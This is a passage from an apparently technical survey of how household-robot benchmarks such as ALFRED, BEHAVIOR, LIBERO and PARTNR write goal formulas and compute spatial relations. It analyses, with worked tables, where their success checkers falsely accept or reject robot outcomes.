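Here m stands for any mug and k for any coffee maker. Each of the three mugs passes once the robot has rinsed it and put it in the coffee maker. Two of the three are false acceptances, because the person asked for a particular mug. No choice of parameter values can fix this, since ALFRED has no parameter for an object's original location or colour.

In the instructions printed in the paper, annotators single out particular objects, such as the blue pencil on the right and the pink towel on the shelf. How often this matters depends on how many objects of the same class the room contains. If the bathroom has only one towel, "a towel" and "the pink towel" refer to the same object, and the class-level condition is exact.

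The class also excludes objects that a person might accept. If the goal requires a mug, an object that the simulator classifies as a cup fails, even if it has a handle and people would call it a mug. Shridhar and colleagues describe a robot that is supposed to put a clean apple in the refrigerator but slices the only apple in the room. The robot can no longer succeed, because no action puts the apple back together, though a person might well accept clean slices.

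### Goals that name the object

LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, has task files in the style of BDDL. Its goals usually name particular objects and regions instead of quantifying over a class. In that style, a goal for the kitchen above might read:

```
(:goal (and (in mug_1 coffee_maker_1)))
```

If mug_1 is the mug by the sink, the robot can't meet this goal with the mug from the cupboard or the mug from the table, a restriction that ALFRED's goals can't express. But if the instruction is only "put a mug in the coffee maker", those two mugs should count as well. The robot has no way to know which mug is specified in the file, so if it chose at random among three identical mugs, it would fail two times out of three.

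BDDL goals can contain both numbered names and variables, so the difference lies mostly in what authors choose to write. Named objects are harmless when the scene contains only one object of each kind. They also make the goal easy to read and show exactly which object must satisfy it, although the author has to pick the right name.

### Lists, order and identity in PARTNR

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which a robot and a human partner do household tasks together. Each of its 100,000 tasks, set in 60 simulated houses, has its own evaluation function, a short Python program that checks for success. Chang and colleagues considered PDDL and BDDL but concluded that neither could express all their tasks in a form that people and language models could easily read. They also objected that BDDL's conditions can't vary over time, so PARTNR's functions receive the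 complete sequence of simulator states from an episode, not just the last one.

The basic unit is a proposition, which applies a relation to lists of objects:

```
is_on_top([spoon_1, spoon_2, spoon_3], [table_1, table_2])
```

A list means "any of these", so the proposition is true if any of the three spoons is on either table. With number=2, two spoons must be on tables, but not necessarily the same table. With arg_match=True as well, both must be on the same table. Longer lists give the robot more choice. A list with a single mug works like a LIBERO goal, and a list of every mug in the house works like an ALFRED class.

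By the paper's count, 68 per cent of the tasks contain a reference that more than one object, piece of furniture or room could satisfy, such as "any chair". The accompanying text gives 100 per cent, which contradicts that count. Only 1 per cent of the tasks require a specific number of objects from a larger set, such as two cups out of five.

PARTNR uses dependencies to control when its evaluation function tests a proposition. The function can test one proposition only after another has become true, only after another has been true and stopped being true, or only while another is true. Propositions alone are not enough for an instruction to carry a cup from the table to the sink and then put it back, because the cup ends where it began and a test of the final state would pass a robot that did nothing.

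One of the paper's examples uses two of these. The robot must take a ball and a bat to the kitchen, set them next to each other, and then move both to the closet. The function tests "next to each other" only while both are in the kitchen, so putting them side by side in the closet doesn't count. It tests "in the closet" only after both have been in the kitchen. Otherwise, a ball and bat that started in the closet would earn credit before anyone moved them.

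Constraints add further conditions on how the propositions become true:

- A temporal constraint lists which propositions must come before which others. If they become true in the wrong order, the task fails.
- A same-argument constraint requires one object to serve as the witness for several propositions.
- A different-argument constraint requires a different object for each.
- A terminal constraint lists the propositions that must still be true when the episode ends.

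The second constraint matters for an instruction to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. Each step has its own proposition, which any two cups in the house can satisfy. Without the constraint, a robot could succeed by bringing two cups to the kitchen, filling two others and putting a third pair on the table. ALFRED's fourth potato condition also requires the same object to meet more than one condition, as does putting two literals inside a single "exists" in BDDL. PARTNR explicitly states which propositions the same objects must satisfy, and the objects can satisfy them at different moments of the episode.

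In the same example, the terminal constraint requires only that the cups be filled and on the dining table. The cups have to leave the kitchen again, so requiring all three propositions to be true at the end would normally make the task impossible.

The different-argument constraint requires the robot to use two different plants for an instruction such as "put one plant on the table and another on the shelf". Without it, the robot could meet the goal by carrying a single plant to the table and then to the shelf, because a proposition without a terminal constraint needs to be true only once.

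A richer language leaves more room for mistakes. Chang and colleagues had a language model, CodeLlama-70B, write PARTNR's evaluation functions. Manual inspection found about half of them correct at first. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent once the model's prompt included a similar function that a person had corrected. Another language model wrote the instructions, which were right about 90 per cent of the time, so both parts were correct in roughly 83 per cent of the generated tasks. If the inspected tasks are representative, around 17,000 of the 100,000 training tasks have a faulty instruction or a faulty function. People checked all 2,000 validation and test tasks, so the reported scores should be much less affected.

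Some functions omit a step order given in the instruction, such as returning the plates to the kitchen before tidying the living room, and so wrongly accept attempts that do the steps in reverse. Others require a particular piece of furniture when the instruction mentions only a room, which rules out good placements elsewhere in that room. This second error affected 5 per cent of the sampled tasks that include steps the robot can't do itself, such as washing dishes.

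As a final filter, Chang and colleagues had people attempt the tasks and removed any that nobody could complete in six tries. Like BEHAVIOR's feasibility check, this detects goals that nobody can meet but not goals that are too easy.

### Two clean mugs on one shelf

The instruction "Put two clean mugs on one shelf" shows the differences side by side. Suppose a kitchen has three dirty mugs on the counter and two empty shelves, an upper and a lower one. There are three ways to choose two mugs and two ways to choose a shelf, so six combinations would satisfy the person who asked. In each style, the goal could be written as follows:

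- **BDDL:** there is a shelf such that at least two mugs are clean and on that shelf.
- **ALFRED:** some mug is clean and on some shelf. This is Clean & Place, with "mug" and "shelf" in the blanks.
- **LIBERO:** mug 1 and mug 2 are clean, and both are on the upper shelf.
- **PARTNR:** two of the three mugs are on the same shelf, and two of the three mugs are clean. A same-argument constraint makes these the same two mugs, and a terminal constraint requires both propositions to be true at the end.

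The ALFRED version is the closest match available, since none of ALFRED's seven task types combines two objects with cleaning. Pick Two & Place would require two mugs, but they could be dirty. The LIBERO version uses a borrowed relation for "clean" so that all four goals test the same properties.

| End state | Intended? | BDDL | ALFRED | LIBERO | PARTNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mugs 1 and 2 on the upper shelf | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
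| Clean mugs 1 and 3 on the upper shelf | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Clean mugs 1 and 2 on the lower shelf | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Clean mug 1 on the upper shelf, clean mug 2 on the lower | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Clean mug 1 and dirty mug 2 on the upper shelf, clean mug 3 in the sink | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
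| Clean mug 1 on the upper shelf, the others dirty on the counter | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

In this example, ALFRED's goal errs only by accepting wrong outcomes, while LIBERO's errs only by rejecting correct ones. The LIBERO goal accepts one of the six correct combinations, and that fraction shrinks as the kitchen gains mugs and shelves. With ten mugs and four shelves, it would accept one in 180.

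BDDL and PARTNR give the same result on every row, but PARTNR's result in the fifth row depends on the same-argument constraint. Without it, mugs 1 and 2 would count as the two on the shelf and mugs 1 and 3 as the two clean ones, so the goal would be satisfied with a dirty mug on the shelf.

PARTNR could also require the robot to wash the mugs before it shelves them. That temporal constraint would reject a robot that put two dirty mugs on the shelf and cleaned them there, even though the final state matches the first row. The other three goals would accept it because they test only the end state. But PARTNR would not require the robot to wash mugs that were already clean, because its "clean" relation reads the object's current state. *ObjectIsClean class*, part of the documentation for the AI Habitat simulation platform, describes this state as a true-or-false value that code can switch in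 either direction.

### Which benchmarks remain in use

LIBERO has the clearest record of active use in 2026. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents as robot controllers on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the object positions and tasks in four LIBERO task sets. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 87.0 per cent of episodes under the official success predicates, which the agent could not access. The paper also cites an earlier result that two trained policies, OpenVLA and π0, averaged above 90 per cent on standard LIBERO but scored 0.0 per cent after such changes. A high score on the original tasks may therefore be weak evidence that a policy can handle a slightly different scene.

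For PARTNR, *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) used the official evaluator without modification to test how well language-model agents use memories about their users. BEHAVIOR has a maintained release with current documentation, which is weaker evidence of use but still suggests that the project is active. ALFRED looks the most dated. Its code depends on a version of AI2-THOR whose documentation Shridhar and colleagues label as deprecated, and they tested the code on Ubuntu 16.04. People may still use the benchmark, but the old software makes new work on it harder.

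## When the goal formula differs from the intended outcome

A goal predicate can be wrong even if the simulator computes every relation perfectly, so that inside(apple, basket) is true exactly when a person would say the apple is inside the basket. The predicate's author may combine these relations into the wrong formula by leaving out a condition, adding one that nobody asked for, naming the wrong object, or writing quantifiers that let different objects satisfy conditions meant for a single object.

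The usual tests, whether a PDDL file parses and whether a planner can solve it, don't catch such mistakes. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn written descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. They point out that a file can pass both tests even though its goal is subtly wrong. Their own procedure added a third check, in which a language model compared the formula with the description. The share of problems that passed all three checks could still differ substantially from the share that matched the benchmark's reference version.

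### Hiding three Easter eggs

One BEHAVIOR-1K chore shows how several of these mistakes can fit into four lines. Three Easter eggs start in a wicker basket on a lawn. The instruction is to take them out of the basket and place them on the lawn next to a single tree. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, print the part of the released goal that matters to the task, here with shorter names:

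```
(nextto basket_1 lawn_1)
(nextto egg_1 tree_1)
(nextto egg_2 tree_1)
(nextto egg_3 scrub_1)
```

The scrub is a bush rather than a brush. In BEHAVIOR's *collecting berries 0*, blackberries are attached to a scrub, and an earlier copy of the egg definition published by BEHAVIOR declares the same bush.

The last line names the wrong object, since the instruction places the third egg at the tree. The first line adds a condition. The basket starts on the lawn, which is not "next to" the lawn in the ordinary sense, so the robot would have to move it, though nothing in the instruction requires that. The numbering also restricts the robot, because even if one egg did belong at the bush, any of the three should do, and this goal accepts only egg 3.

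The goal formula also lacks a line requiring the eggs to leave the basket. If the tree and the bush stand close together at the edge of the lawn, a robot could set the full basket down between them. All four lines would then be true, provided that an egg in the basket counts as next to the tree. A robot may therefore succeed without unpacking the eggs, even though one that follows the instruction fails.

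A later version, in BEHAVIOR's *hiding Easter eggs 0*, drops the bush and replaces the numbered eggs with quantifiers. Its condition for the eggs is

∃ t : ∀ e : nextto(e, t)

or "there is a tree t such that every egg e is next to t". As with the sausages and their tray, this order of the quantifiers makes the eggs share one tree.

The later file also declares tree_1 and tree_*. The asterisk apparently stands for the garden's remaining trees, so any of them can be the tree that satisfies the quantified condition. This fits BEHAVIOR's *Task 6*, the published instruction for the chore, which is to choose any tree, put all three eggs beside it and leave none in the basket. The quantified condition alone doesn't require taking the eggs out of the basket, because the robot could satisfy it by carrying the full basket to a tree. To prevent this, the goal also needs the literal "not inside(e, basket)"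 for each egg.

The earlier goal fits the instruction badly, but it may fit the name of the chore better than the later version does, so whether it was a mistake depends on which of the two one compares it with. Someone hiding eggs for children would probably spread them out, and a bush is a good hiding place.

### One wrong digit and the other moka pot

A quantifier can't always replace an object's name in a goal formula. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a paper on robot policies that take images and language as input, analyzes LIBERO's task files. In the set called LIBERO-Spatial, all ten goals have the form on(bowl, plate). The scene contains two identical black bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its location. If the goal accepted any bowl on the plate, a robot could pass while ignoring the instruction, so the file has to name one bowl, and the two bowls' names differ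 by a single digit.

Chu and colleagues found a file with the wrong object number in its goal. The file defines a task variant in LIBERO-PRO, the modified version of LIBERO on which they tested coding agents. The instruction is "put the left moka pot on the stove", and the scene contains two identical pots. The file places moka_pot_2 in a starting region labelled "left" and moka_pot_1 in one labelled "right", but its goal requires moka_pot_1 to be on the burner.

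In the illustrated episode, the agent checked which way was right in the images from all seven cameras. It then moved the pot from the left region and set it down 1.2 millimetres from the centre of the burner, with its full weight on the stove. The checker recorded a failure, and the same happened with nine of the ten starting configurations.

In the labels of the starting regions, "left" means the same side as it does for the agent, so it is unlikely that the agent and the file's author imagined the kitchen from opposite sides.

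This goal produces both kinds of error, since it rejects the correct pot and accepts the other one. A robot that could place either pot reliably would succeed about half the time if it chose a pot at random, but would always fail if it understood "left".

The numbers in the object names are arbitrary, so exchanging moka_pot_1 and moka_pot_2 throughout the file leaves the task unchanged, but exchanging them only in the goal changes it. Rosa and colleagues use a comparison for PDDL files that can distinguish these cases by checking whether a consistent renaming makes the objects, starting facts and goals of two files all match. However, the comparison requires a correct file, and the flawed LIBERO-PRO file is the benchmark's own reference.

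Another LIBERO-PRO goal requires a mug 100 mm wide to be in a desk-caddy slot 55 mm wide. No robot can achieve this, so a feasibility check like BEHAVIOR's would expose it. But the moka pot goal would pass the same check, because the wrong pot fits on the stove.

### Three lunches in four baskets

Quantifiers avoid the problem of wrong numbers, but a formula can lose track of which objects belong together. Suppose that someone wants three packed lunches, each with a sandwich, a bottle of water and an apple. The kitchen has three of each item and four baskets. An author might write three separate conditions with for_n_pairs, the quantifier for a minimum number of separate pairs:

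- for_n_pairs, n = 3: a sandwich is inside a basket
- for_n_pairs, n = 3: a bottle of water is inside a basket
- for_n_pairs, n = 3: an apple is inside a basket

The robot then packs the baskets like this:

| Basket | Sandwich | Water | Apple | Full lunch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Three baskets contain a sandwich, three contain water and three contain an apple, so all three conditions are true and the checker records a success. However, only basket 2 holds a full lunch. The formula allows a different set of three baskets to satisfy each condition.

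This is not a rare accident. Three sandwiches can go into three different baskets in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, and the same is true of the water and the apples, so the goal accepts 24³ = 13,824 arrangements. In each of them, every kind of item is absent from exactly one basket. The three lunches are complete only if the sandwiches, the water and the apples are all absent from the same basket:

| Full lunches | Accepted arrangements | Share |
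|---|---|---|
| Three | 864 | 6.25% |
| Two | 7,776 | 56.25% |
| One | 5,184 | 37.5% |

Fifteen of every 16 arrangements that the goal accepts are false acceptances. With only three baskets in the kitchen, the mistake would have no effect, because each kind of item would have to be in all three. An author who tested the formula in that kitchen would not notice the mistake, which appears when somebody adds a spare basket.

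To repair the goal, the author can choose the baskets first and put the conditions on their contents inside that choice:

for at least 3 baskets b : (∃ s : inside(s, b)) and (∃ w : inside(w, b)) and (∃ a : inside(a, b))

The variable s stands for sandwiches, w for bottles of water and a for apples. In BDDL the outer quantifier is for_n with n = 3, and each inner one is exists. The three inner conditions now apply to the same basket. In the packing from the first table, only basket 2 meets all three, so the goal is false. Of the 13,824 arrangements, the repaired formula accepts exactly the 864 with three full lunches.

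The repair works without pairs only because the relation is "inside". With "next to", one apple between two baskets could count for both. The later egg goal uses the same quantifier order as the repaired lunches, so the outer quantifier fixes the tree before the inner one ranges over the eggs.

### Goals drafted from fifty videos

Shi and colleagues provide a rough indication of how often released goals differ from their instructions. Their system drafts a BDDL file from a video and a written task description. It identifies the relevant objects from the description, uses selected frames to determine their initial locations and states, and derives the goal from the description. In a test on videos of 50 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, the language model GPT-5.4 compared each draft with the released file. It rated 36 of the 50 drafts as equivalent or partly equivalent to the released file, and in 32 cases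 it rated the draft as the better match for the instruction.

Both numbers are rough, and neither is based on human ratings. The judge gave the egg file's goal only 2 points out of 5, yet the file counts as partly equivalent, so the 36 can include pairs of files with quite different goals. The preference for the drafts is also unsurprising, because each draft's goal is a translation of the written task and the judge scored it on how well it matched the instruction. The totals cover all 50 drafts, including 13 that the system's own verifier, another language model, had rejected. With a sample of this size, a result of 32 is compatible with a true rate from about half to three quarters.

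Shi and colleagues attribute most of the 14 disagreements to decorative objects in the released files, such as sauces and packaging, that the instruction doesn't require. This is puzzling because they had told the judge to ignore decoration, so it should have ignored sauces that only furnish the scene. If the sauces also appear in the goals, they are extra conditions.

Some disagreements may also come from comparing an instruction with a goal from a different version of the chore. The instruction in the egg example requires a single tree, which fits the later goal and contradicts the earlier one, so the judge probably compared a new instruction with an old goal. The bush, which Shi and colleagues call an artefact of how people curated the file, may have been part of an older version of the chore. The study is good evidence that instructions and released goals sometimes disagree, since anyone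 can check the egg case by reading it, but weak evidence of how often they do.

### Spilled water and displaced objects

A goal formula doesn't constrain anything it leaves out, so a robot can spill water on its way to the baskets and still satisfy the repaired formula for the lunches.

A goal's author can protect particular objects, as Stanford's pool-cleaning goal does with the detergent, but only those the author thought to declare. Requiring that nothing else move would be too strict, because a robot that slid a chair aside to reach the table would fail.

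BEHAVIOR's separate measure of disturbance has two forms. Srivastava and colleagues define kinematic disarrangement as the displacement the robot causes in the environment, and logical disarrangement as the amount of change it causes in the symbolic description of the scene. Researchers can add up either one over the whole episode or compute it between two moments, such as the start and the end. To compare different chores, they can also express each measure relative to a human's performance of the same task, using the 500 successful virtual reality demonstrations included in BEHAVIOR.

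Srivastava and colleagues class these measures as efficiency, along with time taken and distance travelled. A mess therefore counts against a robot's efficiency, as slowness does, but never makes the robot fail the task. A researcher can use the measures to rank two successful robots, but not to decide whether either did what the person wanted.

The totals also mix necessary changes with unnecessary ones. Suppose two robots each have to move three books from a table to a shelf. The first moves each book two metres and also knocks a vase one metre down to the floor. The second damages nothing but puts the books at the far end of the shelf, so they travel seven metres in all. If kinematic disarrangement is the sum of the distances, it is seven metres for both robots. Logical disarrangement has a similar weakness. A vase that falls from the shelf to the floor changes two literals, on(vase, shelf)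 and on(vase, floor), and a book that moves from the table to the shelf also changes two. A human demonstration shows how much displacement is normal for the chore, but a total doesn't show which objects moved.

It also matters whether a benchmark adds up disarrangement throughout the task or only compares the start and end states. A robot that empties a cupboard to find the salt and then puts everything back has a large accumulated disarrangement but almost none between start and end. The accumulated total might matter to someone trying to cook in the same kitchen, but someone who comes home in the evening would care only about the difference between start and end.

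The "do no harm" test of Batra and colleagues assigns a pass or fail based on disturbance, but someone has to decide how far an object may move before it counts as harmed, and the right limit is different for a chair and a full glass.

### Definition or measurement

Calling the egg goal wrong assumes that the task exists independently of the formula, which can reasonably be disputed. Srivastava and colleagues define an activity as a set of possible start states and a set of acceptable goal states. If the activity is nothing more than that, the formula that describes the goal states can't be wrong about it, just as the rules of chess can't be wrong about what counts as checkmate, though the task it describes may be odd or pointless.

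On the other view, the instruction defines the task, and the formula measures whether a robot has done it, sometimes incorrectly. Shi and colleagues take this position when they compare their drafts with the released files, treating the instruction as authoritative if the two disagree. To create training data, however, they rewrite the formal goal as a plain English request for the planner. If the request doesn't match the goal, the request is wrong.

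Srivastava and colleagues claim that a BDDL goal condition detects "all semantically satisfactory solutions". If the formula defines the task, this is true but uninformative, because a solution is satisfactory when it makes the formula true. The claim would then hold for any formula, even a pool-cleaning goal that consisted only of "the pool is on the floor".

If the formula measures the task, the claim is substantive and means that the formula accepts every intended state. The formula could still accept unintended states, since a checker that passed every state would also detect all the satisfactory solutions. Judged by the instruction, the earlier egg goal is a counterexample to the claim because it rejects three eggs placed neatly beside one tree. BEHAVIOR also has two definitions for each chore. If both accept only satisfactory outcomes but they accept different ones, at least one definition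 must reject some satisfactory outcomes.

On a more generous reading, Srivastava and colleagues may mean only that a formula accepts every arrangement that fits one writer's version of the chore, without arbitrary restrictions on coordinates. The claim appears in a comparison with benchmarks that accept only a few solutions or impose geometric limits unrelated to the chore. They also acknowledge that household activities are subjective and depend on the situation, which is why they allow any number of definitions. This reading describes BDDL fairly, but it depends on the writer having put that version into the formula correctly, and "all" is too strong if writers can make mistakes.

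The choice between the two views should depend on what the robot was told. In the original BEHAVIOR experiments, the learning algorithms received camera images, depth, readings from the robot's own body and a reward based on the Q score, but no instruction. The formula was the only statement of the task, so there was no instruction for it to misrepresent. A robot in LIBERO-PRO receives a sentence, and any condition in the goal that doesn't follow from that sentence is a hidden requirement. For instance, a robot told only to clean the pool could not know that the brush must end up on the shelf. When researchers present a success rate as evidence that a robot follows instructions, the measurement view seems clearly right, because that claim is about the instruction.

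The two views also disagree about the effect of editing a goal. If the formula defines the task, replacing the bush with a tree created a new task, and the old results remain correct but are not comparable with new ones. If the formula measures the task, the edit corrected a faulty measure, and some of the old results were wrong.

### When the way a result was reached matters

Srivastava and colleagues see it as an advantage that BDDL goals leave the method open, because a benchmark that doesn't prescribe a plan can test whether a robot can make one.

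But sometimes the method is part of what the person wanted. One test is to imagine two executions that end in the same state and consider whether the person would accept both. If so, the method doesn't belong in the goal. If the person would accept only one, no condition on the final state can be correct, because it would either falsely accept the bad execution or falsely reject the good one.

For the Easter eggs, only the final state matters, since nobody minds which egg the robot moved first. An instruction to shake a bottle is clearly about the motion itself. The wording doesn't always show which of the two a person wants. "Wipe the table" names an action, but most people who say it want a clean table and would accept one that the robot had cleaned some other way. A physiotherapist who gives the same instruction as an exercise wants the wiping motion.

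Adding a condition on the method can introduce new errors. Chu and colleagues also tested their agent on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, where the success check for scrubbing a board requires a sweep of at least 10 centimetres. The instruction gave no minimum length. In nine episodes, the agent's measured contact with the board covered between 3 and 10 centimetres, and the check recorded failures. A condition meant to keep a mere touch from counting as success can thus add a requirement for a robot that scrubs a small patch.

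A benchmark may also need to check how a plan reaches the goal because its model of the world allows impossible actions. Shi and colleagues evaluate plans with a fast symbolic program instead of a physics simulator. If a plan puts a candle into a closed basket, the program logs an error but carries on, so an impossible plan can still reach the goal. They therefore report two success rates, one for plans that make every goal literal true and a stricter one for plans that also contain no such errors. For the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tested on BEHAVIOR-1K tasks held out from their system's training, the rates were 90.7 and 76.3 per cent. About one plan in seven therefore reached the goal but included an illegal step. These errors concern what is physically possible, not how the person wanted the chore done, and a simulator with realistic physics should have blocked most of them.

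## How relations such as inside and on top are computed from simulated physics

The grounding of inside(apple, basket), the rule that determines whether the relation holds, uses the shape and position of each object and a list of the surfaces that touch. The simulator updates this information after every step of a few milliseconds. If the rule misclassifies some arrangements of objects, the benchmark can misjudge whether a task is complete even when its goal is written correctly.

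### Five tests in iGibson 2.0

*iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator that ran the original BEHAVIOR benchmark and defines each relation as a short test. Several tests use rays, straight lines the simulator draws outward from an object's centre to find what lies in each direction.

| Relation | The test |
|---|---|
| on top (a, b) | a touches b, and a vertical ray from a meets b below a but not above it |
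| inside (a, b) | two perpendicular lines through a's centre each meet b on both sides of a |
| next to (a, b) | b is level with a, and the gap between them is small relative to their average size |
| cooked (a) | the highest temperature a has reached is at least its cooking temperature and below its burning temperature |
| stained (a) | more than half of the stain particles are still on a |

The test for "on top" gives an odd result for objects on a lower shelf. Suppose a cup stands on the lower shelf of a side table with four thin legs. The cup touches the table, but the table is both above and below it, so the cup doesn't count as on top. Horizontal rays from the cup probably pass between the legs, so it doesn't count as inside either. If the table has solid side panels, the rays hit them and the cup counts as inside. A person would say the cup is on the lower shelf in both cases, so whoever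 writes a goal has to know how the furniture is built to choose the right relation.

"Next to" depends on size because a gap that looks small beside a sofa looks large between two mugs. OmniGibson, the successor to iGibson, turned this into a formula. In its 2024 release (later ones may use other values), the largest permitted gap is

limit = ⅙ × ⅓ × [(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) + (a₃ + b₃)]

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the length, width and height of one object's bounding box, the smallest upright box that encloses it, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are those of the other. Two mugs that each fill a 10-centimetre cube may stand up to 3.3 centimetres apart. A mug on the floor may be 22 centimetres from a sofa that measures 200 by 90 by 80 centimetres. A horizontal ray from one object must also reach the other.

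"Cooked" is the only one of the five that depends on what happened earlier in the episode. OmniGibson's default cooking temperature is 70 degrees Celsius, so an apple that reaches 71 degrees for a single step still counts as cooked after an hour in the refrigerator. A potato slice would likewise still count as heated under a lasting "heated" flag in ALFRED. The test is too weak if the person wanted the apple heated through, because the simulator keeps one temperature for the whole object and doesn't require it to stay hot for any length of time.

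The simulator represents a stain as a set of particles on the surface, and a cloth or sponge removes the particles it passes over. If the threshold is half the starting particles, a table that starts with 20 no longer counts as stained once the robot has removed 10. Someone who asked for a clean table would probably want the other 10 removed too. A threshold of zero would require that, but the robot would then fail if even one particle was in a corner its cloth couldn't reach.

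### An apple near the rim of a basket

An apple resting on other fruit in an open basket illustrates the "inside" test. The basket has solid walls 15 centimetres high and no lid or handle. The apple is 8 centimetres across, and its centre is 14 centimetres above the basket's floor.

OmniGibson's 2024 code first checks that the centre of the apple's bounding box is within the basket's bounding box, and it is, by 1 centimetre. The code then looks for two perpendicular lines along which the basket lies on both sides of the apple. The vertical line fails because a ray cast downward hits the basket's floor but a ray cast upward hits nothing. The code also tries five pairs of perpendicular horizontal lines, each pair turned 18 degrees from the last. The rays along these lines, at a height of 14 centimetres, all hit the walls just below the rim, so the code counts the apple as inside even though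 its top sticks out by 3 centimetres.

If one more piece of fruit raises the apple by 2 centimetres, its centre is above the rim. The horizontal rays then pass over the walls, so the apple no longer satisfies the "inside" predicate. This change doesn't matter to a person, since the apple still rests on the heap and would stay in the basket if someone carried the basket away.

Tall objects fail for the same reason. A flower 50 centimetres long in a vase 20 centimetres high has its centre above the rim, so the test counts the flower as outside the vase. A handle can have the opposite effect. If the basket has an arched handle directly above the raised apple, an upward ray meets the arch and a downward ray meets the floor. If a horizontal line also meets both uprights of the handle, the apple counts as inside again.

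For the basket without a handle, the test comes down to whether the apple's centre is below the rim. A benchmark could move that limit up or down. Here is what three possible limits do to five positions of the apple:

| Position of the apple | Height of its centre | Intended? | Limit 12 cm | Limit 15 cm (the rim) | Limit 21 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the floor of the basket | 4 cm | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
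| On a tin that stands in the basket | 13 cm | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| In the gripper, between the walls | 14 cm | No | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| On top of a heap of fruit | 17 cm | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| On a tray that lies across the rim | 20 cm | No | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The lowest limit gives two false rejections, the highest gives two false acceptances, and a limit at the rim gives one of each. No limit classifies all five cases correctly, because the apple in the gripper is lower than the apple on the heap. As with the cups on the table, the checker also has to test whether the gripper is holding the object.

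### LIBERO's region boxes

LIBERO uses fewer rays and relies more on boxes. Its task files usually name the required objects, but they can also name a region, such as the inside of a basket or the top of a rack, which is an invisible box fixed to the basket or rack. In LIBERO's published code, an object is in the region if its reference point lies within the box, even if the rest of the object does not. The reference point is a single point chosen when the object's model was made.

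The method is fast and easy to inspect, and it avoids the trouble with handles and table legs. But someone has to choose the size and position of every box, and the robot's instruction doesn't mention the boxes.

A badly chosen box can make a predicate reject a reasonable solution. Chu and colleagues found seven LIBERO-PRO episodes in which their coding agent, running Claude Opus 5, had laid a wine bottle along the slope of a wine rack so that it wouldn't roll. The predicate checks whether the bottle's base is within a band only 22 millimetres wide at the foot of the slope, so a bottle that rests 40 millimetres further up fails, however stable it is. These look like false rejections, since the bottle is on the rack, as the instruction requires.

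Chu and colleagues also replayed the final states of the 50 human demonstrations that LIBERO supplies for this task, and only 25 satisfied the predicate. The replay may not have reproduced every final position exactly, but if it did, half of the demonstrations ended with the bottle somewhere the checker rejects.

Drawers raise a similar problem with a less obvious answer. In 14 episodes the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped because a bottle was in the way. The predicate requires the drawer to move more than 140 millimetres of its 160-millimetre range. In iGibson 2.0, a drawer counts as open once it has moved past 5 per cent of its range, or 8 millimetres for this drawer.

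Both thresholds seem extreme. With a threshold of 8 millimetres, a drawer that the robot has jolted would count as open, though nobody could reach into it. With a threshold of 140 millimetres, a drawer open wide enough for a hand could count as closed. Whether 62 millimetres is enough depends on what the person wants to put in the drawer, which the instruction "open the drawer" doesn't specify.

The hidden thresholds also don't affect all robots equally. In the replayed demonstrations for LIBERO's middle drawer, the drawer ended at a median of 156 millimetres. A policy trained on those demonstrations learns to pull the drawer nearly all the way out, so it passes without any information about the threshold. An agent that has only the instruction and its cameras has to guess the threshold. In 42 of the 104 LIBERO-PRO failures that Chu and colleagues classified, the agent completed the task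 as it interpreted it but missed a quantity or region that the instruction didn't state. A comparison between trained policies and such agents therefore partly measures the effect of access to the demonstrations.

### Cream cheese on the rim of a bowl

One of LIBERO's tasks is to put the cream cheese in the bowl. The bowl has no region defined for it, so the goal uses LIBERO's "on" relation for two loose objects. This relation requires that the objects touch, that the upper object's reference point is at least as high as the lower one's, and that the two points are less than 3 centimetres apart horizontally.

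Suppose the box of cream cheese comes to rest at a tilt, with one end in the bowl and the other on the rim. Its reference point is 3.5 centimetres to one side of the bowl's, still well within the bowl, which is a little over 10 centimetres wide. The two objects touch and the height is right, but the checker rejects the placement because the distance is half a centimetre over the limit.

In ordinary use, an object can be "in" a container without being entirely below the rim, like a spoon in a cup. It seems to matter more whether the container holds the object in place. If someone could carry the bowl to the table without losing the cream cheese, most people would say that it is in the bowl, and the rejection is false. But if the box is balanced across the rim and would fall off at the first movement, they would more likely say that it is on the bowl, so the rejection is right.

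Both positions can put the reference point at the same distance, so the 3-centimetre rule can't distinguish them. A simulator could test the difference by copying the scene, moving the bowl in the copy and checking whether the cheese moves with it. This would take more computing time, and someone would have to decide how roughly to move the bowl, but that choice at least relates to the word's meaning.

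### Finished tasks that counted as failures

Researchers who watch recordings of failed episodes sometimes find that the robot had completed the task. In *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of training robot policies and inspected the resulting policies' failures on LIBERO by hand. In some, the simulator didn't register that the robot had completed the task, so the episode ran until the time limit. In others, a collision error made a bowl stick to a ramekin, making the task impossible.

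They write that without these two errors, their policy's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial would be 99.8 per cent instead of 98.8. In 500 trials, that difference is five of the six recorded failures. They don't say how many of the five were unregistered successes and how many were stuck bowls.

They also don't explain why the simulator didn't register the finished tasks. The 3-centimetre rule is a possible cause, because every LIBERO-Spatial task puts a bowl on a plate, and the task looks finished on video even when the bowl is 4 centimetres off-centre. If so, the simulator worked as written, but the threshold was too strict. Jing and colleagues report the same kind of failure in a RoboTwin 2.0 task where the robot places a shoe. They read the code and concluded that some success conditions are too strict, with absolute position limits that can be slightly off.

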